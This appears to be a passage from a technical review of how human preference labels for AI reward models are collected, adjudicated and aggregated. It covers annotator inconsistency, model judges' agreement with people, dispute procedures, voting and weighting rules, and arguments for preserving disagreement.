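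The 44 exact repeats avoid this difficulty, but they are few. The researchers selected them because the scores differed, so without knowing how many repeats matched, nobody can calculate how often people contradict themselves. One person's three ratings of a greeting can also supply three of the 44 cases. The classification is partly circular because the researchers assigned cases to the non-attitude category largely when they could not imagine anyone having a preference about the content. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like predictably ended up there. Careless use of the slider could also explain scores of 10, 50 and 100.

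Better evidence comes from the three PluriHarms prompt pairs that made the same request in different words. In 47 of 281 observations (17%), the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the average ratings of those two prompts were 15 points apart, so annotators may have seen a difference in meaning that the researchers missed.

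### What filtering would change

According to the abstract, filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by over 13 points. The analysis does not support the second figure, because in the body of the paper 13.19 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If both halves rated the same prompts, dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

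The 18.6% figure is hard to trace. In a simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority view on whether the harm rating exceeded 50. The verdict differed from the result for all annotators on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. If the 18.6% combines these counts, it implies a total of about 150 prompts, and filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the verdict on only 17 of them, or 11%. They report no result for a randomly chosen half, which would also have changed some verdicts.

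The researchers measured each annotator's inconsistency within a theme, such as self-harm, by dividing the variance of the annotator's ratings by the variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings. This has little to do with whether annotators change their minds. Someone who carefully separates mild self-harm prompts from severe ones looks less consistent than someone who rates them all 95. Annotators with higher inconsistency gave lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65), which the researchers read as a bias towards permissiveness. It may only mean that people who rate everything in a theme as very harmful have little room to vary.

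Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They found that age, politics, education and other traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer cannot use these traits to screen for inconsistency when hiring.

They argue that a richer model of noise would not resolve the inconsistencies, because non-attitudes need to be excluded while constructed preferences need a better question, and no single noise term can do both. They also doubt that errors will average out over many labels, citing the bias towards permissiveness, which is their weakest evidence. They reject inattention as a full explanation because inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. They accept that human preferences may matter less as developers turn to automatic rewards, but note that safety training and evaluation still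 rely on human preferences. They concede that nobody knows how common the problem is in other datasets.

Their most practical reply is about cost. Repeating 5% of the items in a project of 10,000 annotations adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to catch someone who answers at random but not to rank the rest. With 20 repeats, an annotator whose true consistency rate is 75% could easily score from 55% to 95%. Repeats also can't detect when annotators understand the question differently. If one consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both will pass.

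### How closely model judges match people

Models that judge responses in place of annotators sometimes agree with people about as much as people agree with each other. In the Chinese comparisons, Jin and colleagues found that individual students agreed with six model judges 74% to 90% of the time, and with each other 77% to 80% of the time. For *PanicToCalm*, GPT-4o's choice matched the majority vote of three experts on 44 of 50 pairs. The experts agreed only moderately among themselves, but a majority vote is easier to match than one person's choices.

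Model judges did much worse when the answer depended on one user's taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a model judge predicted users' strong preferences 59.6% of the time, even with access to their stored memories. It chose the personalised answer far more often than the users did.

An average also doesn't show what a judge does when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues think it should often declare a tie in those cases, but their judge named a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed, about the same as the 73% on which they agreed. In MultiPref disputes about whether to comply or refuse, it favoured the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer that relied on this judge would be making a policy choice in favour of compliance without noticing.

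Model judges agree with each other even more than with people. In the Chinese comparisons, pairs of models matched between 90% and 96% of the time. How much a second model's agreement confirms a judgment depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each pick the right response 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 62.5% of pairs and are right on 90% of those. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every pair but are still right on only 75%.

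The evidence suggests that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. This was more common between more accurate models and between models from the same developer.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found the same pattern in grading. They compared three inexpensive language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities and writes no reasoning. On all seven sets of graded items, the four judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels. For HelpSteer2, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people. On the 84 items where Jev was most confident in a wrong answer, the three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts,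 compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies did so in 95%.

Some of these errors may be defensible answers, because most were on items where the human raters had disagreed. But the judges also repeated Jev's errors on items where the raters were unanimous. The judges' pooled score was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge. A developer would learn more by having people label a sample of the items on which its model judges agree, since a second model is unlikely to catch the mistakes there.

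## How disputed labels are settled by people

In adjudication, a designated person or group decides a disputed label. The process starts when independent labels on the same item differ. Someone flags the item, collects the annotators' reasons, works out why they disagree and makes a decision. The team then records the decision and applies it to similar items. Many projects skip most of these steps and take a vote instead.

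### One dispute from start to finish

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much children's paracetamol to give a four-year-old who weighs 16 kg. Response A declines to give a dose and suggests asking a pharmacist. Response B gives a dose and a daily maximum. Three annotators compare the responses separately, and two prefer A while one prefers B. A majority vote would record A as better, and training on that label would push the model slightly towards refusing such questions.

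The annotators' reasons make the two-to-one vote for A look much weaker. The first chose A because the guidelines forbid medical advice. The second chose B because the packet already states the dose, so a refusal protects nobody. The third chose A because the dose in B seemed too high. The two votes for A were based on different reasons, and each reason may be mistaken.

The reviewer should check the dose first, because if it is dangerous, A is better whatever the guidelines mean. The third annotator may have misread 16 kg as 16 pounds, in which case the annotator can correct the mistake. Otherwise the question is factual and should go to a pharmacist.

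Even if the pharmacist confirms the dose, the guidelines still don't specify whether repeating a packet's instructions counts as medical advice. Whoever is responsible for the guidelines has to clarify the rule, and the team then has to find and relabel earlier comparisons that raised the same question. If the team corrects only the disputed item, the training data will contain contradictory labels.

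Clarifying the rule also involves values. One parent may need the answer at night when no pharmacist is available, but another may mistype the child's weight. A pharmacist has no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. If the annotators' job is to apply the designers' judgment to more examples, the developer should decide and write its choice into the guidelines. If the developer wants to know what the public thinks, it should keep all three answers and ask many more people.

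The record should contain the original labels and reasons, the pharmacist's answer, the old and new wording of the rule, the name of the person who decided, and a list of the items that changed. Someone should read the similar items before changing them, because a rule about packet doses may not suit prescription drugs.

*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) describes an annotation tool that measures disagreement between people separately from ambiguity in the item. Annotators discuss the items with more disagreement, which produces new guidelines, while ambiguous items get additional context. If a parent's question leaves out the child's weight, for example, adding it might end the dispute without any discussion.

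Sometimes none of the existing labels is right, so a vote between them cannot produce the right answer. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022) describes a dispute among Kenyan annotators about two ethnic groups, which make up around 17% and 13% of the population. One annotator had labelled the group in power as an ethnic minority. After several discussions, the team created a new label, "large ethnic groups".

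Some disputes may come from unclear rules even after a pilot. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers refined the guidelines using about 50 pilot items, then had five people label each item. All five gave different labels on only about 1% of items, which the researchers take as evidence that unclear guidelines did not cause the remaining disagreements. This evidence is weak because an unclear rule is more likely to split people into two camps, as in the paracetamol example, than to produce five different answers.

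### Written procedures

A project needs to define which disagreements count as disputes. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two researchers scored 4,134 responses on three dimensions and adjudicated when their scores differed by at least two points on any dimension. They reread the item's background information, exchanged written justifications, and agreed on a final score with a recorded rationale. The final score could differ from both originals. They did not adjudicate one-point gaps but tracked them for signs of systematic bias, such as one researcher always scoring more strictly.

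A strict rule for escalating disputes creates a lot of work even when agreement is high. For *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), annotators judged every substantive step in a model's reasoning. They agreed on 95% to 99.9% of the yes-or-no labels, depending on the question, yet 823 of 2,598 responses (31.7%) went to an extra annotator because a single disputed step sent the whole response for review. If annotators agree on 97% of steps, about 26% of ten-step responses will contain at least one dispute.

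China's draft standard on data annotation for generative AI, published for comment in April 2024, sets out a more formal procedure. The draft divides the work among four roles, according to CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Annotators label the data, and reviewers check the labels and return poor work. When annotators' labels differ or someone disputes a label, the reviewer refers the item to an arbitrator, who makes the final decision. Supervisors spot-check people in the other three roles.

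If the arbitrator approves a label, it enters the results. If not, the item goes back for new labels. Nobody may hold more than one role in the same task. The organisation must keep arbitration records. When someone corrects a label, the records must also show both versions, who made each, and when.

The final version of this draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), is looser in some respects. It keeps the arbitrator and the records but also allows disputed items to be discarded. It bars one person from being both annotator and reviewer on a task but no longer bars other combinations of roles, so an annotator could arbitrate a dispute about their own label.

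Neither version requires a correction record to give a reason, so a later reader may learn who changed a label but not why. Both versions are also designed for disputes that end with one approved label or none. That suits factual questions and fixed content rules but leaves no way to record that reasonable people disagree.

### Whether discussion improves labels

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) reports the most detailed experiment on discussion between annotators. Its 316 crowd workers judged either whether product reviews were sarcastic or whether sentences stated that a person had lived or died in a place. They first labelled items alone. Software then grouped them in threes, each with one dissenter, to discuss an item in two rounds of text chat. Each person then privately gave a final answer, which could be "irresolvable". Some people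 dropped out, leaving 308 usable groups, of which 206 had two people against one and 102 had one against one.

On 25 sentences with known answers, workers were significantly more accurate after discussion. Two small control groups reconsidered their answers without discussion, one of them after seeing how the others voted, and neither improved detectably. Exchanging arguments therefore seems to help. But the researchers excluded answers that people had changed to "irresolvable", which may have removed some of the answers most likely to be wrong.

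The paper does not report what share of disputes the groups resolved. Groups were less likely to reach agreement when members attributed the dispute to personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. When members thought the item needed expertise, the groups that did agree were more often wrong. This supports asking a pharmacist about the paracetamol dose instead of having three laypeople discuss it.

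*Cicero* (2018) compares discussion with a cheaper method, in which a worker sees one written counterargument and can then change their answer. On 23 difficult questions about whether a sentence showed that someone had lived in a place, discussion raised average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points and the cheaper method by 6.8. In a word puzzle with many possible answers, discussion raised the accuracy of 12 workers from 66.7% to 98.8%. The researchers had designed each puzzle to have a single best answer, which preference comparisons often lack.

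The workers were also unusually well prepared. The researchers had rewritten the guidelines for the sentence task as five short rules that were easy to cite, and had trained workers to recognise a good argument. Even so, discussing one sentence took about 225 seconds of worker time, compared with 14 seconds for the cheaper method. Workers spent much of the extra time waiting for a partner. Those who had taken part in discussions did somewhat better on new questions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

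*Cicero* suggests that discussion is probably unnecessary for most training data, where collecting more labels and accepting some noise may be cheaper. It would reserve discussion for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions. Discussion also seems worth the expense for gold items and disputes about the guidelines, because one mistake there can affect thousands of labels.

*From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an irony project in which kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.92 after annotators discussed a sample of 100 tweets. The project had also refined its definition of irony, added an "ambiguous" label and had two experts relabel the full dataset, and any of these changes could account for much of the increase.

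### Conformity and deference

A discussion can end in agreement because someone changed their mind or because someone gave up. Schaekermann and colleagues looked for groupthink in 136 groups that had started with two people against one. They found no significant difference between the number of groups that adopted the majority's answer and the number that did not. Their test statistic implies that either 63 or 73 groups adopted it.

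The researchers conclude that their procedure discourages groupthink, but their test cannot establish this. The groups that did not adopt the majority's answer include those that stayed divided, so the dissenter may have persuaded the others much less often than they persuaded the dissenter. Pseudonyms, private final answers and the "irresolvable" option did reduce pressure to conform. However, the researchers also offered a bonus when every member gave the correct answer, which gave a lone dissenter a reason to join the others.

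Disputes were also more likely to end in agreement, and in the correct answer, when some members wrote much more than others. A well-informed member may have persuaded the rest, but in a workplace the person who talks most may be the manager rather than the best informed. The crowd workers were anonymous strangers, so the experiment provides no evidence about annotators whose next contract depends on the reviewer.

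Deference can also affect an adjudicator working alone. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of coding agents, adjudication of 110 labels on which two reviewers disagreed changed 17 of the first reviewer's labels. The first reviewer may have been right in the other 93 cases, or the adjudication may have favoured the existing label. Hiding who gave each label and which came first would help rule out the second explanation.

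Pressure to agree can produce labels that are consistent but useless. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a project that classified television programmes by their violence and focused on high agreement. Its rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a classification few viewers would accept.

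### Comparing the options

| Method | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Third vote | One more judgment | Outvotes the person who noticed the problem |
| Expert ruling | Scarce, expensive time | One person's opinion becomes the standard |
| Discussion | Several people's time, plus waiting | People give in without being convinced |
| Discarding the item | The labels already paid for | Difficult cases disappear from the data |

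When two annotators disagree, a third annotator's vote alone decides the label, so the result is no more reliable than a single label. It is probably less reliable than an average label, since people disagree more often on difficult items. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) also notes that a majority vote on an offensive statement often hides the opinion of the group that the statement targets.

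When there are more than two options, three annotators may each choose a different one. *ReportLogic* (2026), in which annotators compare pairs of research reports, sends such cases to an expert. The expert reads the annotators' reasons and either chooses the better-supported verdict or documents which criteria in the guidelines decide the case. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%) had no majority and went to a senior researcher.

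Experts can find errors that a vote would miss, but they also disagree. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students and AI researchers look for factual errors in chatbots' medical answers, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 check the answers too. They selected 834 sections for adjudication, including 402 on which annotators disagreed and 389 in which only GPT-5 had found an error. On average, annotators had marked an error in about 17% of these sections. Medical experts found errors in 84% of them and fact-checkers in 75%, so a vote among the original annotators would usually have produced the opposite label.

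When two medical experts ruled on the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but they found errors in nearly every section, so chance alone would produce about 80% agreement. Two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time, against about 62% by chance. The adjudicators judged each section before reading the comments from the annotators and GPT-5. Cecil and Freedman warn that a persuasive but incorrect comment could influence the adjudicators, so some of the errors they confirmed may not be real.

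Expert time can also go to trivial disputes. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), pairs of oncologists answered 500 questions about cancer patients' records. The pairs agreed on 65.2%, a senior haematologist settled another 28.6%, and the researchers excluded the remaining 6.2%. Of the settled disputes, 39.2% involved equivalent answers, 36.4% were clinically insignificant, and 8.4% were clinically significant. A junior reviewer could probably have handled many of the equivalent answers. Errors also remained after the rulings. An AI system's answers differed from the agreed ones on 115 questions, and the same haematologist judged the agreed answer wrong on 11 of them.

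The exclusions in that project show how discarding disputed items removes the hard cases. Of the 31 excluded questions, 21 came from the 200 that required combining records over time, ten came from the 100 that required applying clinical criteria to several kinds of document, and none came from the 200 that required looking up a single record. The AI system scored lower on the two harder types, so the exclusions probably raised its overall score slightly.

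Discarding disputed items from preference data may remove the examples the developer most needs. If the developer discards every dispute about medicine doses, the reward model will learn only from cases where it is obvious whether to answer or refuse, and will have no examples of disputed questions such as those about the dose printed on a packet.

Some evidence favours discarding disputed items. *Predicting worker disagreement for more effective crowd labeling* reports that removing disputed tweets improved a model that predicts sentiment, while buying more labels for them did not. This makes sense if most of the disputed tweets were too unclear to teach the model anything, but a better average can also hide worse performance on difficult cases.

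Whether to discard a disputed item should depend on the cause of the dispute. The *SafeTutors* team found 57 items that had passed one check and failed a later one. It removed the 21 whose questions did not test the intended risk. It kept the other 36, which were valid but fitted more than one category, and flagged them as ambiguous.

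## How many annotators' labels are combined into training data

Adjudicating every disagreement would be slow and expensive, so developers usually apply a fixed rule to combine annotators' labels. That rule determines whether a reward model can learn that annotators disagreed.

### Five ways to record a split vote

Suppose five annotators compare two wedding toasts, one funny and one sentimental, and three of them prefer the funny one. The developer can record this in several ways.

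| Rule | What the reward model trains on |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | One win for the funny toast |
| Average | Each toast's mean score, if the annotators gave scores |
| Unanimous items only | Nothing, because the annotators disagreed |
| Every label | Three wins for the funny toast and two for the sentimental one |
| Soft label | One comparison, with a 60% probability that the funny toast is better |

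Averaging annotators' ratings takes into account the strength of each opinion but hides how much the annotators disagree. A toast that everyone rates 3 out of 5 gets the same average as one that half rate 1 and half rate 5.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that predicts 60% of annotators will choose the funny toast has to score it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training on all five labels, or on the soft label, leads to this gap because the average penalty is lowest there, at 0.67. The penalty rises to 1.25 if the gap grows to 3.

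After a majority vote, only the label for the funny toast remains. The penalty is 0.51 when the reward model scores that toast 0.41 higher than the other and 0.05 when the gap is 3, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. A three-to-two vote therefore trains the model toward certainty, just as a unanimous vote does. In practice, other comparisons moderate this. Across many similar pairs with five votes each, the less popular kind of toast wins some majorities by chance, so majority voting turns a 60/40 split among annotators into a split of roughly 68/32 in the labels.

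Separate labels and soft labels differ mainly in weight, since an item with five separate labels counts five times unless the developer corrects for it. A developer can also draw one annotator's label for each item at random on each pass through the data. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves that this has the same expected objective as using soft labels. It also reports a test of both methods on 10,000 images that many people had labelled. On new images, the average penalty for predicting people's labels was 0.51 with either method and 0.73 with majority vote. Accuracy hardly differed (87% against 86%), so the main harm from majority voting was overconfidence. These results may not carry over to tasks such as writing wedding toasts, which, unlike most image labelling, have no right answer.

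*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when annotators systematically disagree, the distribution of their labels is a far better training target than any one person's vote. But a few votes give only a rough estimate of that distribution. If 60% of all annotators prefer one of two responses, a majority of three will pick the other one 35% of the time. All three will agree in 28% of cases, and almost a quarter of those unanimous votes will favour the less popular response. Keeping only unanimous items therefore removes most of the divided cases but makes the rest look clear.

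Developers don't always want a model to match the annotators' split. They may want the best toast it can write rather than a sentimental one 40% of the time. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) found that a version of DPO trained to match soft labels predicted preferences well but could generate worse text. The paper's alternative multiplies the difference between the two responses' scores by 2p − 1, where p is the soft label. At the start of training, a 60/40 pair has a fifth of the influence of a unanimous pair, and an evenly split pair has none. The soft labels in these experiments came from a language model, so the results are only indirect evidence about disagreement between people.

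### Weighting annotators by their estimated accuracy

A simple vote counts everyone equally, although some annotators make more mistakes than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without an answer key. They were working on patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. Their method has four steps:

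1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these guesses. Estimate how often the annotator gives each label when a particular label is correct, and how common each label is.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers settle.

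The error rates from step 2 form a table called a confusion matrix. It can show, for instance, that one annotator misses harmful responses while another flags harmless ones.

Suppose three annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 label responses as harmful or harmless. The two labels are equally common, and each annotator is equally accurate on both. The first annotator labels a response harmful, and the other two label it harmless.

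- If it is harmful, the probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.
- If it is harmless, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

The first annotator is therefore right with probability 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, and the majority is probably wrong. The first annotator would be more likely wrong than right only if at least six annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 all disagreed with them. Over many items, a majority vote among the original three would be correct 79% of the time, which is worse than the first annotator's labels alone.

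Dawid and Skene's method can find these accuracies because accurate people agree with others more often. In this example, the first annotator agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, while the other two agree with each other 52% of the time. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Each result is the product of the two annotators' values of 2 × accuracy − 1. The square of the first annotator's value is therefore 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so the value is 0.8 and the accuracy is 0.9. But 58% is close to 52%, so estimating the accuracies this precisely takes thousands of shared items. If each comparison has only one label, there is no agreement to measure. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the quality of the solution the steps reach is hard to characterise in general.

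The method also assumes that each item has one true label and that annotators make their mistakes independently. Both assumptions can fail for preference data. If most annotators don't check links, for instance, the method will rate them as more accurate than the few who do.

When annotators differ in taste, the method can count some of their votes as evidence for the opposite choice. Suppose seven out of ten annotators always prefer funny toasts and three always prefer sentimental ones. The method can estimate that the seven are almost always right and the three almost always wrong. It then treats a vote for the sentimental toast from one of the three as further evidence that the funny one is better. In an ordinary majority vote, the three would be outvoted, but their votes would still count for the sentimental toast.

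Other weighting schemes are meant to avoid this. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving more weight to annotators who are consistent in their own labeling, so a consistent minority would keep its influence. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) extends measurement-error models to cases where each person has their own true answer. It separates item difficulty, annotator bias and passing mistakes, and includes a diagnostic for whether a shared truth or individual truths fit a task better.

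### Pooling people with different preferences

Most developers of reward models pool all the comparisons and fit one score per response, without an explicit vote on each pair. Pooling still aggregates preferences. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that it ranks responses by Borda count, the average share of people who prefer a response to each of the others. Their result covers cases where choices depend on "hidden context", which is anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can assign any scores.

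Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Share preferring it to each rival | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 over B, 0.6 over C | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 over A, 1.0 over C | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 over A, 0 over B | 0.2 |

A majority prefers A to each rival, but B has the highest average and gets the highest reward. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these shares puts B about 0.31 above A. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, but 60% choose A.

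B wins because everyone prefers it to C. Without C among the responses, A would have won, so developers can change the result by choosing which responses to show annotators. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that adding near-copies of a response can also change the winner. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds that fitted rewards can contradict majority preferences even when every pair of responses is compared the same number of times.

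Choosing B may not be a mistake, because A is the last choice of 40% of annotators and B is nobody's last choice. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes the same pattern with five people choosing a colour, though it calls the result counterintuitive. Borda counts favour broadly acceptable options, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that this is one reason chatbots can feel like "the safe average".

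Borda counts also reward strategic answers. If the 60% who like A pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 0.4 and C's rises to 0.5, so A wins with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences, although an annotator would need to know a good deal about the others to benefit from doing so.

Researchers have not settled how closely the Borda result describes real reward models. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does follow majority preferences when a single evaluator labels each comparison, which is common in practice. Sometimes there is no majority favourite. Suppose a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A,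 and no set of scores can reproduce all three majorities.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

A comparison also doesn't record how much the choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The few who need the grant may be unable to afford college without it. A chatbot trained on pooled comparisons learns to mention the grant less, even though mentioning it would leave users better off on average. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefit from pooled comparisons. They also caution that giving extra weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

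In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how large the loss can be. In their model, each user's utility for a response, meaning how much they value it, is a number between 0 and 1. Users choose between two responses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by a constant s. A larger s means users more reliably choose the response they value more. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

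Suppose s is 5. One fifth of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The other four fifths value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. A wins almost every comparison in the first group and 38% in the second, or about half overall. The other responses also win half of their comparisons, so pooled data can't distinguish A from the rest, even though A's average utility is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08.

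If each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

The limit is 1.08 when s is 1 and 2.53 when s is 5. It rises with s because users who always choose the option they value more, however small the difference, reveal nothing about how strong their preferences are.

For RLHF, the worst case is at most the square of this limit, or 6.4 when s is 5, if there is no restriction on how far the model can move from its starting point. If that movement is capped, which has much the same effect as the usual drift penalty, the worst case can grow exponentially with s. The example behind this result requires annotators to compare responses very different from those the model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when annotators compare the model's typical responses.

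An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback always stays within the limit. It trains a model that no other permitted model would beat, on average, in more than half of comparisons. The limit applies to the worst case, so ordinary RLHF can still do better in some cases. With the earlier rankings, Nash learning would choose A and ordinary RLHF would choose B. If people value their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0, B is better, with an average utility of 0.7 compared with 0.6 for A.

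### Methods that model annotators or groups separately

Several methods avoid reducing everyone's preferences to one score per response, but each needs more data or leaves a decision for later.

| Method | Training objective | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting each annotator | Match each person's own labels | Needs many labels per person, and someone still has to combine the predictions |
| Distribution of rewards | Predict a mean and a spread for each response | Does not show who disagrees, or whether they simply made errors |
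| Group-aware training | Serve every group nearly as well as the best single policy for that group | Requires users' group membership |
| Worst-off-group training | Minimise the largest loss of any group | A small or badly measured group can determine the result |
| Personalization | Maximise each user's own predicted reward | Requires personal data, and cannot settle questions that need one rule for everyone |

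Developers can predict each annotator's labels by training one shared model with a separate output layer for each person. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) does this for a hate speech dataset of 20,148 posts, with layers only for the 106 annotators who had at least 50 training posts. The benefit may be modest. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested individual predictions and soft labels for detecting sexism in Arabic comments. These methods affected which comments the model agreed with annotators on more than they affected the overall level of agreement.

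Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of rewards. In one version, the reward model gives each response a mean m and a standard deviation d, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(d(A)² + d(B)²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's, the formula predicts that 92% of people will choose A when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2.

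They tested the idea on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, hiding whether annotators had judged helpfulness or harmlessness. The reward model attributed much more of the variation to hidden context when they combined the two kinds of data. They also tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into misbehaving. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs. Another version of their method fell to 13% when it cautiously scored each response near the bottom of its predicted range of rewards, and was only slightly less accurate about helpfulness than the ordinary model (66% against 68%). Without the cautious scoring, it scored the harmful response higher in 32% of pairs. Cautious scoring would also penalize a joke that most people love and a few dislike.

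Group-aware training has to handle people who belong to several groups. Ten overlapping groups can form up to 1,024 combinations, too many to train a separate policy for each. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, keep one policy per group and serve each user a weighted mixture of the policies for their groups. Each new comparison from a user updates the policies for all of that user's groups.

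They tested this with ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, simulating one comparison per person. For the worst-served group, distortion was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning, which served everyone the same mixture. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning from the pooled comparisons left some groups worse off than ignoring preferences. The researchers chose the groups after looking at part of the ratings, partly because some groups had unusual tastes, so their method's gain could be smaller for groups fixed in advance.

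Worst-off-group training instead maximizes the utility of the group that fares worst. With the earlier rankings and utilities, it would choose B, which gives each group at least 0.5, because A gives the smaller group nothing and C gives the larger group nothing. A personalized model would give A to the larger group and B to the smaller, so everyone would get their first choice. Personalization is sensible for wedding toasts, but a developer still needs one policy on whether to give out medicine doses.

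A developer can also train the language model itself to reproduce a population's spread of answers. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a small model on US opinion surveys, which reduced the distance between its answers and the public's from 0.22 to 0.13 on survey questions that were not in its training data. A version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability.

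### Whether to preserve disagreement

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, make the broadest case for preserving disagreement. By their account, researchers first treated disagreement as noise because early language systems did narrow tasks with supposedly one correct answer. Researchers later found that it could improve models and began to treat it as a useful signal. Now that chatbots advise people on open-ended questions, the three authors want developers to treat it as a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, and to keep differences in human values in the data whether or not they improve a model's performance.

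They recommend choosing annotators as a survey would choose respondents, releasing each annotator's labels, and collecting ratings and written evaluations as well as comparisons. When a single decision is needed, they suggest recording the reasons on each side, as courts publish dissenting opinions alongside a binding judgment. They accept that all this costs more. They don't want to preserve errors such as misread instructions and careless clicks, but concede that these are hard to separate from sincere differences. Their claim that errors explain fewer than a quarter of disagreements is based on the indirect evidence from Zhang and colleagues.

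Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for disagreement that choosing a single winner would hide. They used 107 prompts about local issues such as religion, language and work, with three model responses to each, and recruited 20 Malaysian participants. Three randomly assigned participants judged each prompt. They marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a short reason, and could accept all three or none.

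In 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses had the support of two or more people. Picking one winner per prompt would discard the other supported responses. The third response, C, had majority support in 73 prompts but won only 14, and would lose 80% of its acceptances. Chua and colleagues conclude that picking a winner measures which response is most widely accepted, not which responses are valid. They add that forced choices can create the appearance of a single preference.

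The 79% is much weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted 65% at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. Ties also affect the results for C, because 44 prompts had no unique winner and the choice among the tied responses was arbitrary. And a reward model gives the runner-up a score, which may be only slightly below the winner's, rather than discarding it. Chua and colleagues trained no model, though they cite an experiment in which the handling of disagreement changed how trained models behaved.

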